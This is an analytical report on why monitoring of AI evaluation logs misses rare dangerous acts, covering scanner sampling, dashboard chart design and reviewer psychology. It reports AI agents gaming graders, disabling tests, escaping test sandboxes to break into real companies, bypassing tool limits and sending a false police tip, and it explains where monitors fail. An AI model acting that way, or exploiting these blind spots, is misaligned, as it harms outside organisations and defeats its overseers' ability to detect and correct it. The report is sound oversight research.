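When a scanner reports only positive detections, Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to also read some of the unflagged transcripts to measure how much it misses. This would have exposed the weakness of their keyword search, because refusals were common. The check is much weaker for rare acts. In the invented example, the scanner leaves about 19,795 transcripts unflagged, of which an average of 1.2 contain an unauthorised action. A reviewer who reads 200 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding one.

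If reviewers read a random 200 of about 20,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing bad, up to 1.5% of them, or about 300, could still be bad by the rule of three (at 95% confidence). The scanner found roughly five bad transcripts, so it could have caught anywhere from 2% to 100% of the bad ones.

To test a scanner for rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running it on a larger collection, writing synthetic examples, or starting with a broader scanner. For instance, an analyst testing a scanner that detects cheating by web search could first flag every run that used the internet and label those by hand. Analysts can also measure the hit rate directly by planting known examples in the review stream.

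Two scanners that work in different ways can also give a rough estimate of the total number of real cases. Suppose a keyword scanner finds four real cases and a language model finds five, with three cases on both lists. The language model caught three of the keyword scanner's four, so its hit rate is about 75% and the true total is about 5 / 0.75, or roughly seven. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both scanners miss the same cases for the same reason, for example because neither received the tool calls.

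Reading transcripts at random is still worthwhile because it can reveal behaviours nobody thought to look for. If an unexpected behaviour occurs in 2% of transcripts, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one example. Random samples and scanners will both usually miss a behaviour that is unexpected and very rare.

### CAISI's search for cheating

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. CAISI used its scanner to search its historical logs for examples.

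The scanner found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer. Some models found walkthroughs of hacking exercises online, and others working on old software bugs looked up newer versions of the code. In "grader gaming", a model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specific weakness they were supposed to find. On SWE-bench Verified, some models disabled checks in the code to make it pass its tests.

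Cheating appeared in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. At 4.8%, someone who read 61 random transcripts would have a 95% chance of finding an example. At 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 for the same chance.

Hamin and Edelman call these rates lower bounds, and CAISI's filtering supports that. The published rates count only cheating that led to a successful solution, so they leave out failed attempts. The confidence threshold also removed any real cases that the reviewer models scored low. CAISI sensibly gave the reviewer models an "other" category alongside the known types, to catch cheating that nobody had anticipated.

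The rule of three also affects how to read CAISI's results for individual models. On Cybench, Hamin and Edelman report three solutions found online by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by at least nine other models. If these four cases are 0.3% of the logs, there were roughly 1,300 logs, or at most about 120 per model if CAISI had divided them evenly. Finding no cases in 120 runs is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 2.5%, and GPT-5's three cases in 120 would also be 2.5%. A model with no detected cases may therefore cheat as often as GPT-5. CAISI did not run every model equally often, so the evidence for some is weaker still.

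Newer models seem to cheat often enough for a reviewer to find examples by reading transcripts. The news site The Decoder reports that when the UK AI Security Institute searched its own hacking evaluations in 2026, it found cheating in 67 of 475 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (14.1%) and in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview. The testers hadn't prompted either model to cheat. These figures aren't directly comparable with CAISI's, because the models and tasks were different and CAISI counted only successful cheating. But at GPT-5.4's rate, a reviewer who read 20 random transcripts would have a 95% chance of seeing an example.

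### Anthropic's searches in 2026

Break-ins to real organisations were much rarer, and Anthropic found its first ones only after another company reported a similar problem. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking evaluations. It stopped them all that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and by the next day it had identified three incidents among the 141,006 runs it examined.

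In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

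The incidents took up more than a brief part of their runs, each of which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. Some of the transcripts had been in its logs since April without Anthropic noticing the incidents, and the two affected organisations it reached in July hadn't noticed them either. Once Anthropic searched, it found the incidents within about a day, so almost all of the delay came from not searching. In its August post, Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

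A sample can easily miss an incident that occurs in a single run, because the chance of including that run equals the share of runs sampled. Suppose Anthropic had checked a random 10% of the runs with a perfect scanner. It would have had a 34% chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, but only a 10% chance for each of the other two incidents. It would have had a 0.3% chance of finding all three incidents and a 47% chance of finding at least one. Finding one might have been enough to start a wider search.

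US Rep. Casar's office argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since a later sample could have included a similar run. But Anthropic began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, not an alarm of its own, which supports the basic criticism.

Filtering then failed in the July review, when the AI agent searching for relevant transcripts missed a set. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic relied on an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The missing set contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January.

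The missing set changed the problem's apparent start date as well as the count. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven. A chart drawn in July would have shown the break-ins starting in April, but April was only the earliest date in the transcripts the agent had selected.

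The first three incidents had also suggested a trend, which later evidence weakened. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. In September, Anthropic reported that when it re-ran the newest model from points in its transcript, the model usually continued the attack. The early version of Opus 4.6, which was older than all three, had tried to abort its task before it broke into outside systems.

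Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and sub-agent logs. The first pass kept only the 9.2 million with signs of internet access. This was a sensible way to look for more incidents of the same kind, but it could have missed other harms, such as a model damaging an internal system without leaving any sign of internet access in the transcript.

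A second pass over 9.2 million transcripts also needs to be very accurate. If Claude had wrongly escalated only 0.1% of them, staff would have had 9,200 harmless transcripts to read. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the first three incidents and found that one monitor would probably have missed one of them.

Anthropic said the search found no other cases of similar or worse severity, which did not rule out less serious ones. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the break-ins and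 says they had minimal real-world impact.

### Failing to look and failing to find

Anthropic's October report also covered the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, so most of the delay was in detection.

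Some scanners could easily have missed the tip. As ABC News describes them, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A scanner that checked whether Claude had broken an explicit instruction might reasonably have found no violation. Checking whether Claude had given false information to a real organisation would have been more likely to catch the tip.

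Tips to the police also went through a filter. Fortune reports that the website's records listed this one as spam and that the site never forwarded it. This saved detectives from following a false lead, but the people most likely to complain to Anthropic therefore never saw the message.

It is unclear whether one of Anthropic's scanners examined the transcript and passed it, or whether nothing examined it until September. The first problem would require changing what the scanner looks for, while the second would require scanning more transcripts.

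| Case | What kept it from reviewers | Type of failure | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents found in July | Automated checks generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts | Not looking | Checking every run, preferably while it was still going |
| Fourth incident, from January | The AI agent's search missed a set of transcripts | Filtering | Comparing the agent's selection with a full list of evaluations |
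| Refusals in hacking challenges | The keywords didn't match the models' wording | Filtering | Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts |
| False police tip | Unknown | Unclear | Scanning for false statements to outsiders as well as broken instructions |

Anthropic's reports are good evidence that dangerous acts can fail to reach a reviewer, but they describe scans and don't show that a chart misled anyone. A dashboard built on the same records would have had the same gaps. A reviewer couldn't tell from a count of zero whether the scanner had examined every run and found nothing, examined only a tenth of them, or never received the relevant set.

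Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt training and evaluation runs when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. These changes should leave fewer runs unexamined, but they will also produce more flags. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 4.8 million harmless transcripts in a collection of 481 million.

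## Which chart designs show an outlier, and which bury it?

A dangerous act that gets through sampling and filtering can still be hidden by the chart. Every chart has settings, such as the width of a histogram's bars or the amount of smoothing on a line, and analysts often leave them at the defaults. Experiments with sales figures, temperatures and random numbers, but not AI logs, show that these settings strongly affect whether viewers notice something odd. People probably see shapes and colours in much the same way whatever the data describes, but dangerous acts are usually far rarer than the oddities in these studies.

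### Histograms, density plots and dot plots

*Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested three common ways to show how values are spread out. A histogram divides the values into ranges, called bins, and draws a bar showing how many values fall in each. A density plot turns each value into a small bump and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. The width of the bumps is the bandwidth, and a larger bandwidth gives a smoother curve. A dot plot draws one dot per value, and its opacity determines how dark a single dot looks.

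Participants saw 20 small charts at a time and had to pick the one with a flaw, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The other 19 each showed 50 random values from a bell curve. The flaw was a gap, a value repeated many times or a clump of outliers at one end, and it involved 10, 15 or 20 points. Participants knew which kind of flaw to look for. The analysis covered 30 people, who each judged 81 sets of charts.

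They chose correctly 48.6% of the time. Accuracy depended on both the flaw and the type of chart:

| | Histogram | Density plot | Dot plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 39.8% | 64.3% | 41.7% |
| Gaps | 25.5% | 43.5% | 46.8% |
| All flaws, including repeated values | 40.9% | 56.8% | 48.3% |

The settings sometimes mattered more than the type of chart. With seven bins, participants found the histogram with a gap only 7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 14 bins, they found it 36% of the time. A gap narrower than a bin only makes one bar a little shorter, which also happens by chance. Sturges' rule, then the default in both the statistics software R and the web charting library D3, gives seven bins for 50 values. When the flaw was ten identical values among the 50, participants found it 35% of the time in a heavily smoothed density plot and 85% of the time in a dot plot with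 faint dots, where the ten dots piled up into one dark spot.

No setting worked best for everything. Heavy smoothing blurred gaps and repeated values but made outliers easier to find, because a clump far from the other values grew into a wide hump while stray points merged into the tail. Wide histogram bins can also help by collecting scattered outliers into one bar.

That advantage probably doesn't extend to very rare acts. The outliers in the experiment made up 20% to 40% of the data, while the six unauthorised actions in the invented set make up 0.12% of the affected model's 5,000 runs. If the tallest bar of a histogram represents 2,500 runs and is 300 pixels high, a bar for six runs would be less than one pixel high. A logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the count by ten, would help. If it ran from 1 to 10,000, the bar for six runs would take up 19% of the height. A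 bar for a single run would have no height, though, so the axis should start below 1.

Participants also had more help than most reviewers get, because they knew that a flaw existed and what kind it was. But they had no special training, and individual accuracy ranged from 11% to 85%, so experienced analysts might do better.

Correll and colleagues also wrote a program that searched ordinary-looking settings for those that best hid a flaw. When they added ten identical values to a set of 50, the program found settings that made the histogram, density plot and dot plot look almost the same as before. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) call a chart a "mirage" if it looks plausible but leads to a wrong conclusion. A reviewer who sees nothing strange in a chart has little reason to change its settings.

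Smoothing can also make data appear where there is none. In an example from *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (2019), a violin plot, which is a mirrored density plot, shows values in an empty gap between two clusters.

*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) discusses quantile dot plots, a less familiar design that makes small shares easier to judge. Each dot represents an equal share of the data, so a viewer can estimate the size of a tail by counting dots. If 100 dots showed the 200 runs of the affected task, three of them would represent the six unauthorised actions. If the same number showed all 5,000 runs, each dot would represent 50 runs, and the six actions would not have their own dot.

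### Overlapping points

When n dots of opacity a overlap, their combined opacity is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Correll and colleagues found that the charting tool Vega-Lite uses a default opacity of 0.7. At that setting, three overlapping dots are already 97% opaque, so they look much like 3,000. In pilot tests, even 50 points produced an almost solid black line, so the researchers used opacities of 0.35 and below in their experiment.

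Very faint dots cause the opposite problem. Suppose a dot plot of the affected model's scores has 4,994 runs at 1 and six at 10. If the dots are opaque, the reviewer sees two equally dark dots and can tell that at least one run scored 10, but not how many did. If each dot is only 1% opaque, the overlapping dots at 1 look solid, but the six at 10 add up to only 6% opacity, and a reviewer could easily overlook them. Faint dots are therefore better for finding repeated values than isolated ones, which are easier to see when the dots are opaque.

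Jittering, which moves each dot a small random distance sideways, would let a reviewer count the six dots without making them fainter. In a scatterplot, if the software draws the flagged runs first, in red, thousands of grey dots may cover them.

### Equal statistics, different shapes

Despite these faults, charts can reveal things that summary statistics cannot. The best-known demonstration is the Datasaurus, a set of points that the data journalist Alberto Cairo arranged in the shape of a dinosaur. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2017), by Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice, adds twelve more sets, including a star, a circle and a set of parallel lines. Each has 142 points, a horizontal mean of 54.26, a vertical mean of 47.83, a correlation of −0.06 and matching standard deviations. Matejka and Fitzmaurice made them by repeatedly moving points slightly towards the new shape, allowing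 only moves that left these statistics the same to two decimal places.

*Four types of ensemble coding in data visualizations* (Szafir, Haroz and colleagues, 2016) reproduces four sets of points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have a correlation of 0.816 and the same best-fitting line, y = 3 + 0.5x. In one of them, ten points share the same x value and one distant point creates the entire correlation.

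These sets are contrived, so they show only that very different data can have the same statistics. But ordinary scores can have a similar problem. If a model's harmless runs have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and six of its 5,000 runs are dangerous and score nine points higher than usual, the standard deviation across all runs is about 0.59. A model with no dangerous runs and slightly more varied mild scores could have the same standard deviation and almost the same mean. A dot plot with opaque dots would immediately distinguish the two models.

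Charts that show only summary statistics lose this advantage. A basic box plot shows the median, the middle half of the data and the extremes, so two sets with different shapes can produce identical boxes. A basic box plot would still show that the highest score was 10, but some versions leave out extreme points to keep the chart tidy.

### Finding a peak and judging an average

Reviewers often look at scores over time, and the best display depends on what they want to find. Albers, Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization*, compared eight displays on six tasks. Participants saw a year of made-up daily sales, divided into twelve 30-day months. Each participant used one display to answer one type of question, such as which month had the day with the highest sales or which month had the highest average. Eight people tested each combination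 of display and task, and each gave 32 answers. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks for six of the displays:

| Display | Highest single day | Highest monthly average | Most outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart | 87.5% | 47.7% | 36.7% |
| Line chart with a bar for each month's average | 93.0% | 85.9% | 33.6% |
| Line chart with a moving average and marks for monthly highs and lows | 88.7% | 56.3% | 34.0% |
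| Colour strip, with one stripe per day | 59.4% | 60.5% | 31.3% |
| Colour strip with the colours shuffled within each month | 43.0% | 77.7% | 23.0% |
| Smoothed colour strip with outliers drawn as wide bands | 61.7% | 52.3% | 66.8% |

People found peaks more reliably when the chart showed values as height rather than colour. They judged averages better from colour, unless the chart drew the averages for them. Szafir and colleagues suggest that the visual system can easily blend many colours into an overall impression, while position conveys the outline of a shape. A peak changes the outline, but one dark stripe among 360 may barely change the overall colour.

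Adding bars for the averages to a line chart raised accuracy on averages from 47.7% to 85.9% without reducing accuracy on peaks. So a dashboard can sometimes show both clearly, at least for a series short enough to draw in full.

Counting outliers was much harder than finding the highest point. Most answers were right only with the display that used wide bands, because the software had already identified the outlier days. A dashboard could mark flagged steps in the same way, but it would also repeat the scanner's mistakes, making false alarms very noticeable and leaving missed acts unmarked.

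### How a line chart loses a spike

A long time series has more points than a screen has columns of pixels, so charting software usually condenses it before drawing the line. The software can average the points in each time bin, replace each point with a moving average, or draw only some of the points. Any of these can remove a brief spike.

Suppose that a monitor gives each of the 10,000 steps in an agent's run a risk score. Ordinary steps score 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and one dangerous step scores 10. The chart has room for 100 bins, so each bin covers 100 steps. The average in the bin with the dangerous step will typically be:

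(99 × 2 + 10) / 100 = 2.08

The averages of the other bins vary around 2 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.08. About 16 of those 99 bins will therefore average more than 2.08, and the dangerous step won't stand out in the chart. If the software instead draws a vertical line from the lowest to the highest score in each bin, the ordinary bins will run from 1 to 3 and the bin with the dangerous step from 1 to 10.

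Other common methods have these effects on the same spike:

| Method | What happens to the score of 10 |
|---|---|
| Average of each bin | Becomes about 2.08 |
| Every hundredth step | Has a 1% chance of appearing |
| Last score in each bin | Has a 1% chance of appearing |
| 1,500 steps chosen at random | Has a 15% chance of appearing |
| Lowest and highest score in each bin | Always appears |

Drawing every hundredth step is an example of uniform subsampling, a common way to smooth line charts. Rosen and Quadri (2020) compared smoothing methods, found that this one produces poor results, and recommended avoiding it where possible.

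An exponential moving average works differently. It gives each new point a weight of 1 − w and gives the previous smoothed value a weight of w:

smoothed value = w × previous smoothed value + (1 − w) × new value

The dangerous step scores 8 points above the average. With the smoothing weight w at 0.9, it raises the smoothed line by 0.8, which a careful viewer may notice, but with w at 0.99 it raises the line by only 0.08. The effect is then multiplied by w at each later step, so with w at 0.9 about a third of it remains after ten steps. A single event may therefore look like a problem that began suddenly and faded gradually.

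Weights & Biases makes software that AI developers use to chart training runs. It designed its exponential moving average to match the one in TensorBoard, Google's charting tool, with a correction that keeps the first few values from being biased towards zero. Its current documentation lists a time-weighted version as the default smoothing method.

Weights & Biases has changed how its charts select points. An older page, *Sampling and Bucketing*, describes drawing 1,500 random points from any longer series. When users grouped several runs, the software divided the horizontal axis into 200 equal segments and averaged the points in each. The current default is "full fidelity" mode, which the company says preserves extreme values by dividing the axis into buckets.

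Even so, a reviewer may have to turn on another setting to see a spike. According to Weights & Biases, its software calculates each bucket's minimum and maximum for optional shading, but the line appears to use the bucket's last value. If so, a spike earlier in the bucket would be visible only in the shading.

Random sampling is still available, but Weights & Biases warns that it sometimes leaves out important spikes. It also picks different points each time, so a spike could appear in one viewing and not the next. In this mode, the "Ignore outliers" option leaves out points below the 5th percentile or above the 95th, which would remove the one dangerous step even if the sample had included it. In full fidelity mode, according to Weights & Biases, the same option keeps the points and shades the outer regions.

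In a bug report reposted by Lightrun, *Default Line Plot sometimes does not show outliers, even without enabled smoothing*, a user describes a chart of the time per training step with a spike at step 1,564. A second chart, of data loading time, seemed to have no spike there, and its nearest available point was step 1,563. According to the older documentation, the software sampled each measure separately, which would explain the mismatch. With this kind of sampling, a reviewer comparing two measures of an agent's behaviour could wrongly conclude that only one of them had changed.

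Drawing the minimum and maximum of each bin avoids these problems. *Mr. Plotter* (2021) describes a tool that draws the minimum, mean and maximum, which preserves the outline that a chart of every point would have. But one wrong score looks the same as a real event. If 1% of harmless steps wrongly scored 10, about 63% of the 100-step bins would contain at least one, and the chart would become a nearly solid band that hides the real event. The range also can't show whether a bin contained one high score or fifty.

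### When smoothing helps

Smoothing can also make an anomaly easier to find. *ASAP* (Rong and Bailis, 2017) charts the number of taxi passengers in New York over 75 days. In a chart of hourly averages, the daily rise and fall hides a drop during Thanksgiving week. Weekly averages make the drop obvious, and monthly averages hide it again.

Their method, ASAP, chooses the length of the moving average automatically. It looks for the smoothest line, defined as the one whose changes from point to point have the lowest standard deviation. To avoid smoothing too much, it requires that the kurtosis must not fall. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values:

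kurtosis = E[(X − μ)⁴] / (E[(X − μ)²])²

Here μ is the mean of the series and E means the average over all its points. Raising deviations to the fourth power gives the largest ones much more influence.

Rong and Bailis tested ASAP with 700 online workers and five data sets. The workers read a description of an anomaly and chose which fifth of the chart contained it. ASAP's charts improved accuracy by 21.3% and reduced response time by 23.9% compared with charts of the raw data. ASAP also did better than M4, a method that condenses a series while preserving its visible shape. This is good evidence that a less faithful chart can be more useful.

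Most of the anomalies were long, though, such as the week-long drop in taxi use and a warming trend over several decades. For the warming trend, a chart that Rong and Bailis had deliberately oversmoothed worked even better than ASAP. The study therefore supports smoothing for lasting changes but is much weaker evidence about isolated events. The participants had also read a description of the anomaly, unlike a reviewer who doesn't know what to expect.

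Rong and Bailis recognised that smoothing can hide isolated events. In their example, every value in a series lies between −1 and 1 except for a single 10. A moving average would shrink that point and lower the kurtosis, so their smoothing method, ASAP, leaves the series unsmoothed. It did the same with a real series of Twitter mentions of Apple, which was smooth except for a few peaks.

This safeguard may fail in a long series. In the run of 10,000 steps, the one score of 10 raises the kurtosis only from 1.5 to 2.4. Averaging random scores moves the kurtosis towards 3, the value for a bell curve, so ASAP's rule would probably allow enough smoothing to flatten the spike. ASAP also condenses the data to about one point per pixel before it applies the rule. For a week of readings taken every second, each point on a laptop screen 2,304 pixels wide would combine about 262 readings. If ASAP averages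 them, as its use of moving averages suggests, a one-second spike will lose nearly all its height before ASAP checks the kurtosis.

A chart of minimums and maximums has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a change in the average. Suppose that for 1,000 steps the agent's average score rises from 2 to 2.5 because it scores 3 more often and 1 less often. The averages of those ten bins will be around six standard deviations above normal, which is easy to see. But the lowest score in each bin will still be 1 and the highest 3, so the range won't change. Averages are therefore better for finding a gradual rise in refusals after a model update, and maximums are better for finding a single break-in. *Mr. Plotter* draws both on the same chart, and Rong and Bailis suggest drawing ASAP's smooth line over an M4 chart of the original data.

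### Colour scales in heat maps

A heat map like CAISI's gives each pair of model and task its own cell, so other tasks can't dilute a rare act. Whether a reviewer notices the cell depends on the colour scale. *Investigating Ethical Data Communication with Purrsuasion* (2026), which describes an educational game about deciding what data to disclose, includes rules for judging whether a chart reveals a peak, and for coloured cells those rules also make the answer depend on the scale.

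A grid of the invented set would have 100 cells, one with a rate of 3% and the rest at zero. If the scale runs from white at 0% to black at 100%, a natural choice for percentages, the affected cell will be only 3% of the way to black, or about eight shades from white on a screen with 256 shades of grey. If the scale instead ends at the highest rate in the grid, the cell will be black and easy to spot among 99 white ones.

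A single large value can undo this. If a broken test makes the scanner flag 80% of one model's runs on another task, the scale will end at 80%, and the cell at 3% will again be almost white. Correll and colleagues point out a similar problem with histograms. Software often scales the bars to the tallest one, so when that bar grows, the others shrink.

A designer can cap the scale so that every rate above a limit gets the darkest colour. With a cap of 5%, the cell at 3% would be 60% of the way to black. But a low cap hides differences among the worst cells. With a cap of 1%, rates of 1.5%, 3% and 80% would all be black, and a reviewer might open the broken test first and never reach the unauthorised actions. Labelling the darkest colour "1% or more" would at least warn the reviewer that black cells can have different rates, and printing the rate in each cell would show how much they differ.

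With a logarithmic colour scale, the designer doesn't have to choose a cap. On a scale from 0.5% (one run in 200) to 100%, the cell at 3% would be about a third of the way to black. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so cells with no flagged runs need their own colour, and cells with no data need another. It also makes small differences look larger, much as a shortened axis does in a bar chart. Cells with one and two flags in 200 runs would get visibly different shades, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

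Scaling each model's row separately makes comparisons between models misleading. The darkest cell for a model whose highest rate was 0.5% would be as dark as the darkest cell for a model whose highest rate was 80%. Even with a good scale, other dark cells can make an outlier harder to notice. Szafir and colleagues cite evidence that people detect an outlier more by how unusual it is in the whole display than by how it differs from its neighbours. One dark cell in a white grid would stand out, but much less if a faulty test had also darkened an entire column on the other side of the screen.

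## Why do reviewers miss what is on the screen?

A reviewer can miss a dangerous act even when a chart shows it clearly or a scanner has flagged it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who search medical scans or luggage images. Like log reviewers, they spend nearly all their time looking at harmless material.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. Volunteers looked at each image for as long as they liked and decided whether it contained a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

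Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence affects two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and how long they search before giving up. It did not change sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell targets from harmless items. Consistent with this, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

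*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of about 50%. At low prevalence, people's threshold for saying "yes" was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be inflated, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But the shift is so large that missing studies are unlikely to overturn it.

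A higher threshold is often sensible. Suppose a share b of cases is real, and the evidence in front of a reviewer is L times as likely to appear in a real case as in a harmless one. To minimise the expected cost of errors, the reviewer should report the case when:

L > ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, L must exceed 1 when half of the cases are real, and about 3,300 when 0.03% are, as in the invented set of 20,000 transcripts. At that lower rate, if a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, L need only exceed 0.03, so the reviewer should report even a faint suspicion. People may carry over a caution that works well in everyday life to a job where misses are far worse.

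The effect also seems to occur in real clinics. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read just the 100 added cases in a laboratory, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

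The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. A higher threshold may not explain all of the difference in miss rates. False positives fell only from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, which could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the miss and false-positive rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. A higher threshold alone would have raised the miss rate to only about 17%, below the rate seen in the clinic. The lower d′ in the clinic is weak evidence of a real loss of sensitivity, because there were only 50 cancers and the mix of readers differed.

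Some laboratory misses are probably slips, made because people get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives this explanation for misses in some circumstances. It is less convincing for the clinic, where radiologists had to file a report on each case.

Still rarer targets may be harder to catch. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from rarity and how much from unfamiliarity. Both would affect someone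 reviewing AI logs for a kind of act they had never seen.

Remedies have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms. In the breast-screening comparison, inserting known targets worked no better than having two people screen each image, though such targets can still measure how much reviewers miss. Kunar and colleagues reduced the effect by giving people false feedback that exaggerated their misses, but a company would struggle to keep deceiving its own reviewers.

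### Things nobody is looking for

People in those experiments knew what they were searching for. People can also miss something visible when they don't expect it and are concentrating on another task, which is called inattentional blindness. In a study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it.

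In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed this and 13 other papers. They criticised many for small samples, unclear rules for deciding who had noticed the object, or objects that participants might have expected. For example, Drew and colleagues asked three increasingly specific questions about the gorilla but did not say which answers counted as noticing it.

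A gorilla is also irrelevant to a patient's health, so a radiologist could do the job well without seeing it. The review covers a more realistic test, in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans that included a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, where someone looking for lung nodules has little reason to look. Similarly, a reviewer checking whether an agent cheated on a test might read only its final answer and the grader's response, and never reach the command that copied a password.

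Reviewers are more likely to spot a problem if they are told to look for it. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. When the researchers told two radiologists to look for that kind of lesion, the two found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. But reviewers can only be told to look for problems that someone has already thought of.

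The evidence closest to log review comes from a study of how physicians read written reports. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked 90 physicians to read four radiology reports and describe any abnormalities within 12 minutes. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, and only 22% noticed it.

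Kates and colleagues counted physicians as noticing a sentence only if they marked or mentioned it, so some may have seen it and thought it unimportant. Ignoring the eye finding would not have hurt a patient. Still, the large difference between the two sentences matters for transcripts, because a dangerous command usually looks like the hundreds of ordinary commands around it, which makes it more like the eye finding than the television quote.

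Expertise does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing anomalies. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. They interpret this as a sign of skill at filtering out irrelevant information. Hults and colleagues report that standard tests of cognitive ability barely predict who notices unexpected objects, so companies probably can't prevent these misses by hiring people who score well. They suggest adding a second reviewer with a different goal, for whom the unexpected object might be relevant.

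### Starting with a hypothesis

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a specific question has a similar effect on data analysis. They invented a body mass index and a one-day step count for each of 1,786 people. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. One group of students tested three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then reported anything else they could conclude. The other group was given no hypotheses and reported what they concluded from the data. Among 33 students, the odds of discovering the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for those without hypotheses (p = 0.034).

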